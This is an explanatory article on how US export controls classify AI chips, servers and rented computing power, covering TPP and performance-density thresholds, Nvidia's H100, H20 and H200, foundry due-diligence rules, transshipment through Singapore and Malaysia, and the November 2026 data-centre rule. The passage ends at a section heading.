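# Export control classification of AI chips and models: review, recognition and disputes across borders

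## What are export classification and security exclusions?

Export controls are laws that prohibit sending certain goods, software and technology out of a country without the government's permission. This permission is called a licence, and it can cover one shipment or a whole class of shipments. The controls began with weapons and now also cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, such as a machine tool that can cut turbine blades for airliners or fighter jets. Governments publish control lists so that exporters know which items are sensitive. The lists describe items mostly by technical parameters such as speed or precision. Classification means deciding whether an item matches an entry on a control list and, if so, which one.

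The United States has included advanced AI chips in this system since October 2022. A chip's classification depends largely on its computing power, and servers containing listed chips have their own entry.

Other laws use the word "security" for a different purpose, in clauses called security exclusions that limit when the law's own rules apply. Trade treaties let a state break its trade commitments to protect its security, and some AI laws don't cover defence and national security work. An item that one government has listed as a security risk does not necessarily fall under these exclusions, because they are in separate legal texts with their own tests, and mostly different people apply them.

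### Lists, licences and end uses

Three US departments share responsibility for export controls (Cremean, 2025, *AI Export Controls*). The State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury runs sanctions against named countries and persons, and the Commerce Department handles dual-use items through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which defines dual use broadly to include terrorism and law-enforcement applications as well as military ones. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and each entry on its control list has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN).

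The EAR apply to far more than the items on the list. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, every item in the United States is "subject to the EAR" unless a specific exclusion removes it, and so is every item of US origin anywhere in the world. For example, an office chair made in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but because it matches no entry on the list, it gets the residual label EAR99 and can go to most places without a licence. Being subject to the EAR means only that BIS has jurisdiction. Under other parts of the regulations, the need for a licence depends on the item's entry, the destination and the people involved.

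An end-use control is a licence requirement that depends on what an item will be used for or who will use it, in addition to any list entry. Some end-use controls cover items that appear on no list. For example, Singapore Customs' *Strategic Goods Control Overview* describes a "catch-all" for any goods or technology likely to be used for weapons of mass destruction, listed or not. Others add a condition for listed items. The United States adopted one of these in November 2026 for advanced chips and servers bound for data centres, in any country, that rent large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other states.

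### One server, from the United States through Singapore to Malaysia

Suppose an American manufacturer sells an AI server to a company in Singapore, which sends it on to Malaysia. The server is already subject to the EAR while it is in a Texas warehouse. The manufacturer classifies it, and if it contains advanced AI chips, it probably falls under ECCN 4A090, the entry for computers containing listed chips.

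Shipping an AI server to Singapore is an export, and a US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence for it. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that BIS named Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil as places with an unacceptable risk that chips will be diverted to countries such as China. Shipments to recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. If two identical servers went to the same Singapore data centre, one for a US-owned tenant and one for a locally owned tenant, only the second would need a licence.

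The manufacturer also cannot treat Singapore as the destination if it knows that the server is only passing through. Under the EAR, shipping goods through one country to another counts as an export to the final destination.

In Singapore, the server also comes under a second legal system. Singapore Customs distinguishes three ways foreign goods can leave the country. Goods in transit stay on the ship or aircraft that brought them. Transhipped goods are unloaded and sent onward under a through bill of lading, with no local consignee. In the example, a Singapore company has bought the server, so sending it to Malaysia falls into the third category, ordinary export. It needs a permit if the server matches Singapore's own control list or falls under the catch-all.

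Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry, in its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, called the American chip entries unilateral controls that it has no legal obligation to enforce, though it expects companies in Singapore to take them into account. An exporter may therefore need an American licence but no Singaporean permit for the same shipment. Conversely, an exemption in another country does not automatically apply in Singapore, and Singapore Customs lists assuming that it does among common offences.

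Under the EAR, the trip from Singapore to Malaysia is a re-export, a shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. It needs its own authorisation because Malaysia is also on the November list. If the Malaysian buyer later sells the server to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer, which the EAR define as a change of end use or end user within one foreign country. The November data-centre control also applies to later changes of use, even if the server's current holder had no part in the original sale, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

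Servers have taken this route. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that the American suppliers Dell and Supermicro had sold to Singapore-based companies and that then went to Malaysia. According to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister believed the servers might contain Nvidia chips but did not know whether Malaysia was their final destination. The suspected offence, making a false statement about where the servers were going, carries up to 20 years in prison, whereas exporting strategic goods without a permit carries at most two on a first conviction. The Star's *One more individual with AI chip fraud charged* (2026) reports that another person was later charged over an alleged conspiracy in 2024 to mislead Dell about who the end user would be.

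Singapore did not need to decide whether anyone had broken American export law. The minister said "we can only enforce our domestic laws", and Singapore had to ask the United States and Malaysia for documents showing the rest of the goods' journey.

A deemed export happens without anything crossing a border. If the manufacturer in Texas shows controlled design documents for the server to an engineer who is a foreign national, the EAR treat this as an export to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule covers technology and source code, but not object code, the compiled form of a program that a machine runs. Letting the engineer inspect the finished server is an export only if the inspection reveals controlled technology. Deemed exports have already come up with an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In June 2026 the Commerce Department eased a licence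 requirement it had placed on the model, and its letter expressly freed deemed exports to Anthropic's own foreign employees and to those of approved organisations, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

Items made abroad can also be subject to the EAR. A server assembled in Malaysia with American parts, for example, is generally covered if controlled US content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent if it is going to one of a few embargoed destinations such as Iran. A $400,000 server with $120,000 of controlled American parts exceeds the 25 per cent threshold because those parts make up 30 per cent of its value. For chips, the foreign direct product rule matters more, because it applies US controls to certain foreign-made items produced with US technology, whatever share of their value is American.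 The November rule kept that scope worldwide for advanced computing items.

### From a Wassenaar entry to national law

*Revising export control lists* (2018) traces most control list entries to lists that groups of states agreed on decades ago. For conventional arms and most dual-use electronics, the group is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members decide by consensus. The World Trade Organization (WTO) describes these decisions as politically binding, meaning that an entry has legal force for exporters only once a state enacts it.

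The Wassenaar Arrangement revises its control lists in a cycle of about a year. Privacy International's *A guide to the Wassenaar Arrangement* describes how working groups settle the technical questions before a plenary, usually in December, adopts the changes. The Arrangement then publishes the new lists, and governments write them into their own law. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) amends its list by publishing a rule. The European Union has a single dual-use list in an annex to a regulation, and member states' authorities issue the licences.

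Singapore is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but bases its control list on Wassenaar's lists. Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions* says the current list draws on the 2024 Wassenaar munitions list and the 2024 EU dual-use list, which combines Wassenaar's entries with those of three other groups covering nuclear, chemical and biological, and missile technology. Singapore published the order on 1 October 2025, and it took effect two months later.

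Two states that have copied the same control list entry may apply it differently. *Revising export control lists* stresses that companies, regulators and foreign governments always interpret the lists in more than one way. States may also reach different decisions about a shipment, because the Wassenaar Arrangement leaves the choice to transfer or refuse an item entirely to each participating state.

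A state may also add its own entries, because the lists agreed under the Wassenaar Arrangement are a minimum. One reason to do so is speed. The Arrangement works by consensus, so any member can block a proposal, and the rift with Russia, which is a member, has made agreement harder still. The other reason is that some aims do not fit the Arrangement. Under its founding terms, it is "not directed against any state or group of states", while the American chip controls are plainly meant to limit what China can obtain. The United States probably could not have got those controls through Wassenaar in their present form, even if Russia had cooperated.

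When a state imposes a control alone, other states have no duty to help, which causes much of the complexity in the server's journey. If Singapore and Malaysia had the same entry and applied it in the same way, the United States would have much less need to regulate re-exports between them.

### Two kinds of security exclusion

The first kind of exclusion excuses a trade restriction. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's main treaty on goods, broadly prohibits members from restricting exports by means other than duties and taxes, and export licences are among the prohibited means. An American licence requirement for servers going to Malaysia appears to be such a restriction. But Article XXI of the GATT allows a member to take certain measures that it considers necessary for its essential security interests. If Malaysia brought a complaint, the United States would rely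 on that article. It has long maintained that such a clause is self-judging, meaning that only the state invoking it may assess whether its conditions hold. The parallel WTO treaty on services has a similar exception, which could matter for rented computing power.

A security exclusion limits the scope of an AI law. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence and does not require its parties to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests.

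Only a state can plead the GATT exception, and it does so to defend a measure of its own, such as a licensing rule. A company can rely on the AI Act's exclusion, but it has to show that a particular system qualifies because of its purpose. For example, two identical servers in a European data centre have the same ECCN even if one runs only a targeting system for a defence ministry and the other runs a public chatbot. Of those two systems, only the targeting system is outside the AI Act.

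### Four separate questions

Any dispute about a chip, a server or a model can raise four questions, and people arguing about AI controls often switch between them.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Who normally answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the item match a list entry? | The item's technical characteristics and the wording of the entry | The exporter, often with the manufacturer's help; the export control agency on request |
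| Does this transfer need a licence? | The entry, destination, recipient and end use, and any exceptions | The exporter at first; the agency can impose a requirement by rule or by letter |
| Should the government grant the licence? | The government's judgment of the risk, under its review policy | The licensing agency, in the United States BIS together with other departments |
| Does a security exclusion apply? | The wording of the treaty or AI law, and the measure or activity at issue | For a treaty, the state invoking it, then possibly a trade tribunal; for an AI law, the company or public body concerned, then regulators and courts |

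Exporters do much of the classification themselves. Singapore Customs tells traders to compare their product's specifications with the control list and, if in doubt, to ask the manufacturer. Traders can also apply to Customs for advice on a classification. American exporters classify most items without any official involvement. BIS will classify an item when an exporter requests it, but under its regulations this classification may not serve as a determination that the item is subject to the EAR.

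A correct classification may not settle whether an export needs a licence, because the requirement can differ even when the item is the same. The server for an American-owned tenant in Singapore matches the same entry as its neighbour's but needs no licence under the destination rule. An end-use control can also require a licence for an item that is on no list. BIS can also send one company an is-informed letter, which tells it that specified exports now need a licence.

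An export that needs a licence may still be granted one. Under the November rule, A&O Shearman reports, BIS presumes denial of most applications for China and other arms-embargoed destinations, reviews some lower-performance items for China case by case, and presumes approval for a further group of countries and the United Arab Emirates. A company that objects to a refusal may therefore accept the classification of its chip and dispute only BIS's judgment of risk, which measuring the chip cannot settle.

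The fourth question is the only one that an export control agency does not ordinarily answer. BIS can explain why it listed a class of servers, and that explanation could become evidence before a trade tribunal, but BIS has no authority to decide what Article XXI of the GATT allows. The server's ECCN is even less useful under the AI Act, where the outcome depends on whether a particular AI system has an exclusively military, defence or national security purpose. The ECCN does not show this, since the same code applies to the ministry's server and to the one with the chatbot.

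## How is an AI chip classified?

AI chips have their own entry on the American control list, ECCN 3A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added it along with 4A090, the entry for servers.

An exporter classifies the chip first, because 4A090 has no performance threshold of its own. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) describes it as covering computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain chips listed in 3A090. A server therefore matches 4A090 whether it contains one listed chip or eight, but a rack of a hundred chips that each fall slightly short of the 3A090 thresholds does not.

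Many servers encrypt data, and the list has separate entries for encryption equipment. In 2022 BIS covered this overlap with a general phrase that applied to any other listed item meeting the performance parameters of 3A090 or 4A090. BIS (2023) replaced the phrase with new ".z" paragraphs in nine other entries. An AI server that counts as encryption equipment may therefore be classified under 5A002.z or 5A992.z instead of 4A090, and the chip controls still apply to it.

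### How to calculate a chip's performance

Paragraphs a and b of 3A090 cover processors. Paragraph c covers high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor in the same package. For processors, the entry uses two measures, total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. The formula for TPP is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations take up most of an AI model's computing time. Manufacturers count each one as two operations in their datasheets, which is why the formula contains a 2. An exporter can usually apply the formula by multiplying the datasheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

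Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip multiplies. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so a raw count of operations would depend heavily on which format the manufacturer chose to advertise. Multiplying by the bit length removes most of that effect. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800 either way. If the formats give different results, the highest counts. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) show how much the format matters. They criticise a popular estimate of Nvidia's progress for mixing 16-bit figures for old chips with 4-bit figures for new ones, and they find a rate of improvement a little over half as high.

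Recent Nvidia chips can skip some multiplications by zero if at least two of every four consecutive values are zero, and Nvidia often advertises the resulting doubled speed in its datasheets. The entry counts only dense operations, meaning those done without this shortcut, so an exporter who copies the most prominent number from an H100 datasheet will get a TPP twice the correct value.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that compute) with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area, so a designer can't lower the density by adding a large, cheap piece of older silicon.

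The thresholds, which date from October 2023, combine the two measures:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but below 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but below 5.92 |

A chip needs to satisfy only one row. Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres are outside both paragraphs if their TPP is below 4,800. This excludes most gaming chips, but not the fastest. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has a TPP of roughly 5,300, and after the 2023 rule the company made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

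### The H100, H200 and H20

Nvidia's H100, H200 and H20 are data-centre chips from the same generation with the same 814-square-millimetre die. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The H20 is a version for China in which Nvidia disabled much of the computing circuitry. The figures below use Nvidia's published speeds for dense 16-bit operations.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Entry |
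|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 19.4 | 3,350 | 3A090.a |
| H200 | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 19.4 | 4,800 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | None |

The H100 and H200 have more than three times the TPP that paragraph a requires. The H20 doesn't meet any row of the threshold table, but it comes close to one in paragraph b, which requires a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density between 1.6 and 5.92. The H20 has a density of 2.9 and a TPP of 2,368. It would have been listed if it performed 150 trillion operations per second instead of 148.

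The H20's large die also helped it avoid a licence requirement. Paragraph b covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their density is at least 3.2. The H20 would have reached that density, and needed a licence, if it had delivered the same performance on a die smaller than 740 square millimetres. Nvidia disabled circuits but left them on the die, so they still counted towards its area.

### Why BIS dropped the interconnect test

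The 2022 version of 3A090 used a different test, which covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on an early version of the TPP measure and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once that must constantly share results, so BIS had a reason to treat a fast connection as part of what made a chip dangerous.

Nvidia's A100, then its main AI chip, had a TPP of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same computing power but did not match the entry because its interconnect ran at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later slowed the H100's interconnect to make the H800, which did not match the entry either.

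The slower connection hindered training less than BIS had assumed in its 2022 test. BIS (2025) later explained that it had learned some chips not covered by the original entry could train AI models almost as well as those it covered. Engineers can arrange a training run so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while doing other calculations. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

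The 2023 rule removed the interconnect condition, which brought the A800 and H800 into paragraph a on their computing power alone. It made performance density the second measure instead. Without a density limit, a designer could split one powerful processor into several smaller ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and a customer could buy more of them. A small chip with a TPP of 1,700 and an area of 200 square millimetres has a density of 8.5, so it falls under paragraph a even though its TPP is only about a third of the main threshold.

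BIS also wanted a simpler entry. Companies had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and that firms without them would either break it unknowingly or refuse lawful sales to be safe. BIS disagreed that the rule was so hard to understand, but it consulted its industry advisory committees on the parameters and rewrote the entry to make the calculation easier. An engineer with a datasheet and a die measurement can now do the calculation in a few minutes.

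### The H20 letter of April 2025

Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the 2023 thresholds. It gave up far more than the A800 had. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 15 per cent of the H100's, which is a serious loss for training a large model. The new entry did limit TPP, the quantity it measured.

3A090.a and 3A090.b do not measure memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory. When a language model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights and often spends more time waiting for them than calculating. The H20 reads memory about 19 per cent faster than the H100. It also kept the H100's full 900-gigabyte-per-second connection to other chips, because the interconnect test had been removed.

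This weakness in the entry probably grows with time. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips at dense 16-bit operations doubled about every 1.4 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. As this gap widens, memory limits performance on more kinds of work, and computing power alone becomes a less accurate measure of what a chip can do.

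On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the company now needed a licence to export the H20 to China and other arms-embargoed destinations, or to companies with headquarters there. BIS did not amend the entry to impose this requirement. Nvidia disclosed it to investors a few days later and expected to write off up to $5.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. According to the disclosure, the requirement also covered any other Nvidia chip with the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

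This was an is-informed letter, so it imposed a licence requirement on one company without reclassifying any item. The H20 remained outside 3A090. The requirement rested on the risk of a particular end use, so the government could rely on properties that are not in the entry, including interconnect speed, which BIS had removed from it eighteen months earlier. BIS began granting licences for the H20 in August 2025.

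Any list of public numerical thresholds will probably lead to chips like the A800 and the H20, which are sometimes described as loopholes. A manufacturer needs to know which products it may sell before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a design, and once it knows the limit, it will build the best product it can within it. The government can then choose a better parameter, which took about a year in the case of the A800, or send a letter, which takes effect at once but gives other manufacturers no published limit to design to. Chips built just within the limit matter less when the parameter closely tracks the ability the government is worried about. TPP tracks a chip's ability to train models fairly well, but its ability to run finished models rather badly.

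### The January 2026 change for China

For most of the period since 2022, BIS reviewed applications to sell listed AI chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant showed an unusual reason to approve. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

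BIS named two products that meet these limits, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 is comfortably within both. According to AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000, so BIS appears to have set the limits to fit existing chips. Nvidia's next-generation B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a bandwidth of about 8,000.

BIS also tried to stop chipmakers from again designing chips to fit the threshold. The policy applies only to chips that were commercially available in the United States when the rule appeared, which excludes special models made for export, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. Applicants must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample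 in the country and certify that the performance figures in the application are accurate.

Most of the other conditions concern supply and use:

- Exports to China must not delay orders from American customers or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for them.
- The total computing power of a product that goes to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers for use at home.
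- The chips may not go to military or intelligence users, and such users may not reach them over a network.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote customers with links to China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

Under case-by-case review, BIS and the other departments can deny an application even if it meets every condition. BIS expected only about 100 more applications a year.

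The policy is also narrower than its publicity suggested. It covers only direct exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. The presumption of denial still applies if a distributor in Singapore wants to re-export the same H200 to Shanghai, or if an H200 goes from Texas to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. A day before the rule took effect, the White House also announced a 25 per cent tariff on imported chips within the same performance limits, with exemptions for chips that stay for domestic use. Since Nvidia has its chips made mainly in Taiwan, an H200 that enters the United States for testing and then leaves for China would appear to incur the tariff.

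None of this changed the classification of the H200, which is still in 3A090.a. The control list is in part 774 of the EAR, and the January rule amended only parts 742, 744 and 748, which deal with review policy, end uses and application requirements. Memory bandwidth is one of the two limits in the new policy, but it is still not among the 3A090 thresholds for processors. The 21,000 figure affects a company's chances of getting a licence for China, but not whether it needs one.

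Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the policy change shrinks the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The first figure is about 6.7 times the second, which is also the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's, so the change amounts to treating the H200 instead of the H20 as the best chip that China can buy. But the H200 is still a controlled chip, so the smaller gap applies only if BIS grants Chinese buyers the licences. The gap is still 23.6 times for chips they can buy without a licence.

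### What the foundry can't see

All these calculations require the exporter to know the chip's specifications. Nvidia knows them, but a factory that makes a chip for another company may not, and the factory is also an exporter when it ships the finished product.

Most AI chips pass through at least two manufacturers. A foundry, which the EAR call a front-end fabricator, makes the silicon to a customer's design. An outsourced assembly and test company, or OSAT, may then package the dies and test them. The foundry knows how small the transistors are, because that depends on its own manufacturing process, but it often can't tell what the finished chip's TPP will be. BIS found that contracts may forbid a foundry to analyse the customer's design file, that the file may not reveal the chip's performance, and that an OSAT may later combine a die with seemingly modest performance with other parts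 to make a product above the thresholds.

In 2023 BIS told foundries to treat a planned product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. They had to assume that it might need a licence and investigate, whatever the customer claimed about its performance. But some chips with fewer transistors can exceed the 3A090 thresholds, and a customer could order a die just below the count and have an OSAT add the rest. The danger of diversion was clear by late 2024, when the Taiwanese foundry TSMC reportedly stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer. Analysts had found a TSMC-made die in an AI processor sold by Huawei, which American rules bar from receiving such chips.

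In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof by adding a note to 3A090.a. The note presumes that certain advanced logic chips belong in that paragraph when a foundry or an OSAT exports them. It applies to logic chips made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a more advanced one, or with non-planar transistors. These include processors for phones, cars and network equipment as well as for AI. According to Morrison Foerster, the note also presumes that the chip is designed or marketed for data centres. A foundry therefore can't avoid the presumption by pointing out that a chip with a low TPP looks like a phone processor.

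Under the January 2025 version, the manufacturer could overcome the presumption in three ways:

1. The designer is "approved" or "authorised", in which case the manufacturer can rely on the designer's own statement of the chip's performance.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed places, and confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit rises in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.
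3. An approved OSAT packages the chip and confirms the same thing.

The second and third routes use transistor counts instead of TPP because the manufacturers can check them. The foundry can closely estimate the count by multiplying its process's transistor density by the die's area. The count is a much poorer indicator of AI performance than TPP, but BIS chose it because the exporter would have to take a TPP figure on trust.

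### Approved and authorised designers

An approved designer is a company on a public list in the EAR. Companies apply for a place on the list to the End-User Review Committee, a group of officials from several departments. The first list included Nvidia, AMD and Apple, as well as companies not usually thought of as chip designers, such as Boeing. Approved OSATs are on a separate list.

Authorised status is a temporary substitute that needs no decision by the committee. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in EAR group A:1 or A:5, which consist mostly of Wassenaar members and close American partners. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent company may be located in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. The designer must also agree to give the foundry information about itself and its orders, which the foundry passes on to BIS.

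BIS planned to tighten this status on 13 April 2026. From then on, a designer would also have to apply for approval, and it would lose its authorised status 180 days after applying. Four days before the change was due to take effect, BIS (2026) postponed it to 31 December 2026.

### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the way out

Customers from almost anywhere could use the two routes based on transistor counts. A shell company in Malaysia could order a chip for a Chinese client, and if the finished product had few enough transistors, the foundry did not have to ask whether the customer was trustworthy. BIS's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed these routes for many designers because, the agency said, companies that use advanced manufacturing in third countries need oversight.

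According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a manufacturer generally can't overcome the presumption by counting transistors if the chip's designer is located in, or has an ultimate parent in, one of the rule's five diversion-risk countries, such as Singapore, or a country in the EAR's groups D:1, D:4 or D:5. The designer has to be approved or authorised instead. Location and parentage are separate tests, so the manufacturer has to check both. The restriction covers a French company's design subsidiary in Singapore as well as a Singaporean company's design subsidiary in France.

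The rule also requires a licence to ship a 3A090.a chip to any destination if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. The January 2025 presumption had worked together with a worldwide licence requirement in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule and has now formally withdrawn it. Without a new requirement, a chip that the presumption placed in 3A090.a could still have gone to many countries without a licence.

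Suppose an Israeli company designs a network chip with 20 billion transistors and a negligible TPP, a Taiwanese foundry makes and packages it, and the customer is in Germany. Until November, the foundry could confirm the transistor count and ship the chip as an unlisted product. Now it can't, because Israel is in group D:4. The designer can't be authorised either, because Israel is in neither A:1 nor A:5. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israeli designers for this reason and predicts immediate disruption for any without existing approval. Unless the committee approves the company, the foundry needs an American licence to send the chip to Germany, even though the chip is far below the 3A090 thresholds.

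Foundries and packagers lose business in such cases even when nobody doubts their own compliance. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times, described the approved-OSAT route as a fast track for orders from designers in third countries and reported concern that reducing it would hurt Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging companies.

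A designer in Taiwan or South Korea can rely on authorised status for now. After 31 December, it will have to apply for approval to keep that status. If the committee doesn't list it within 180 days of the application, the designer's chips fall back under the presumption unless they qualify through one of the transistor-count routes.

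## Is renting computing power an export?

A company in Shenzhen needs an American licence to buy an H100, but it can rent one in a data centre in Frankfurt. The chip stays in Germany and only the results reach China. From 2009, BIS's published position was that renting out computing power this way is a service, not an export. The November 2026 rule narrows that position, so the chips may now need a licence if the rented power is large and the customer has its headquarters in China or certain other countries.

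### The opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

In October 2008 BIS received a question about firms that let customers store data or run programs on distant computers. BIS (2009) replied with an advisory opinion, a letter interpreting the regulations for the person who asked. BIS reasoned that exporting means shipping or transmitting a commodity, software or technology. A firm that only supplies computing capacity sends the user none of these, so its service is not subject to the EAR. If the firm also sends the user a controlled program to install at home, sending the program is an export.

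The customer can still be an exporter. An American engineer who uploads controlled design data to a server in Ireland has exported it, and under the opinion the engineer, not the cloud provider, is generally responsible. Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out that this put the burden of compliance on users and that BIS had addressed only a limited range of situations.

Two later opinions extended the reasoning. The January 2011 opinion, listed in BIS's *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", dealt with foreign employees who maintain a provider's servers and may see customers' controlled technology. The provider needs no deemed-export licence for those employees because it isn't the exporter of its customers' data. BIS (2014) applied the 2009 reasoning to online stores whose customers use an application in the cloud without downloading it. According to DeButts (2014), this completed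 the guidance on how cloud companies could lawfully serve customers abroad without a licence.

None of this freed the hardware, which stayed subject to the EAR wherever a cloud company installed it.

Under the opinions, Chinese companies could apparently still rent computing power lawfully after the first chip controls of 2022. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there supplied computing power to China. Some of the chips were probably smuggled onward, but a company that could rent them had less reason to risk smuggling.

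### What section 744.24 covers

The November rule (91 FR 74970) added section 744.24 to the EAR. BIS applied the new licence requirement to the hardware. Anyone who exports or re-exports covered items, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know the items are destined for a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for companies headquartered in listed countries.

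The covered items are the processors in 3A090, the servers in 4A090, the matching ".z" items, and associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory. Foreign manufacturers can't rely on the usual allowance for small amounts of American content. If a German firm builds H100s into its own server and knows that the server will go to such a data centre, the American share of the server's value makes no difference.

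The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally of the United States. National Law Review notes that the text does not cover data centres inside the United States, because installing a chip there is not an export. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Dallas without triggering section 744.24, but could not do the same in Frankfurt.

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. A supplier must obtain information about how the data centre screens its customers and be able to show it to BIS. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead. No licence exceptions apply, and BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

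### How many chips reach the threshold?

Aggregate TPP is the combined TPP of all the chips in a group. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,824, so 758 of them total 11,994,592 and 759 total 12,010,416. National Law Review says 758 chips are enough to cross the threshold because it uses a slightly higher figure for each chip. The difference hardly matters in practice, since H100s usually come in servers of eight and it takes 95 servers to cross the threshold on either figure.

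| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

This is a low threshold for a large AI developer. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have a combined TPP of about 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

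The licence requirement depends on the computing power available to covered companies, not the size of the data centre. Suppose the Frankfurt data centre has 2,000 H100s, totalling 31.6 million TPP, and a Chinese carmaker rents 700 of them. Its share is 11.1 million TPP, so section 744.24 requires no licence. If the carmaker rents another hundred, its share rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence.

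If two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 chips each, they exceed the threshold only when their rentals are combined. The rule does not make clear whether to combine them, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Because the rule uses the plural "companies", a cautious operator would do so.

The rule is clearer about chips spread across several sites, because it counts "linked data centers" together. These are facilities networked to operate as one by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. A purely digital link is enough. If the carmaker rents 400 chips in Frankfurt and 400 in Paris from an operator that runs the two sites as a single pool, the total is 800. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese and other covered customers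 from the rest.

TPP is a rate, so aggregate TPP doesn't reflect how long the chips are rented. A company that rents 800 H100s for a weekend has access to the same aggregate TPP as one that rents them for a year, although the second can do about 180 times as much computing.

### Customers and their customers

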